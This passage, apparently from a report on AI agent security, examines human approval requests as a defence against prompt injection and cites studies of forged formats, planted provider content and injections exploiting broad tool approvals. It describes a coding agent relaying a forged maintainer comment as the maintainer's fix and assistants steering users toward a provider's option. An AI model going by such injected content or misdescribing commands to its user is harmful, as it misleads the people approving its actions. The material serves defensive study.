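Poorly designed approval requests add to the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from the rest of the computer, reduces the need for approval requests. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

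Requiring human approval protects less against persuasion than against forged formats. A forged role tag or an encoded command means nothing to a manager, while an urgent request from a familiar supplier may work on both the manager and the agent. But an agent can turn a forged format into persuasion when it asks for approval. When Choi and colleagues forged a maintainer's comment, the coding agent asked for approval and described the command as the maintainer's fix. A user who trusted that description would probably have approved the command.

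*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) measured how planted content affects whether users approve the actions an assistant suggests. Content from a service provider raised approvals of the provider's preferred option by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points across three test environments. The users were language models, so the size of the effect on people is unknown. Part of the increase came from the assistant recommending that option more often, rather than from users being easier to convince.

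More specific approvals can prevent some of these failures. Dongol shows that if a user approves the use of an email tool rather than an exact message, an injection can use that approval to send a different message first. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties approval to the action's real effect instead of the agent's description of it. For the invoice agent, the request would show the amount, the account number and a warning that the account isn't in the supplier register. The agent's own description might have been only "pay the updated invoice". In tests on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, the attacks that still succeeded used web requests that the policy allowed without requiring approval.
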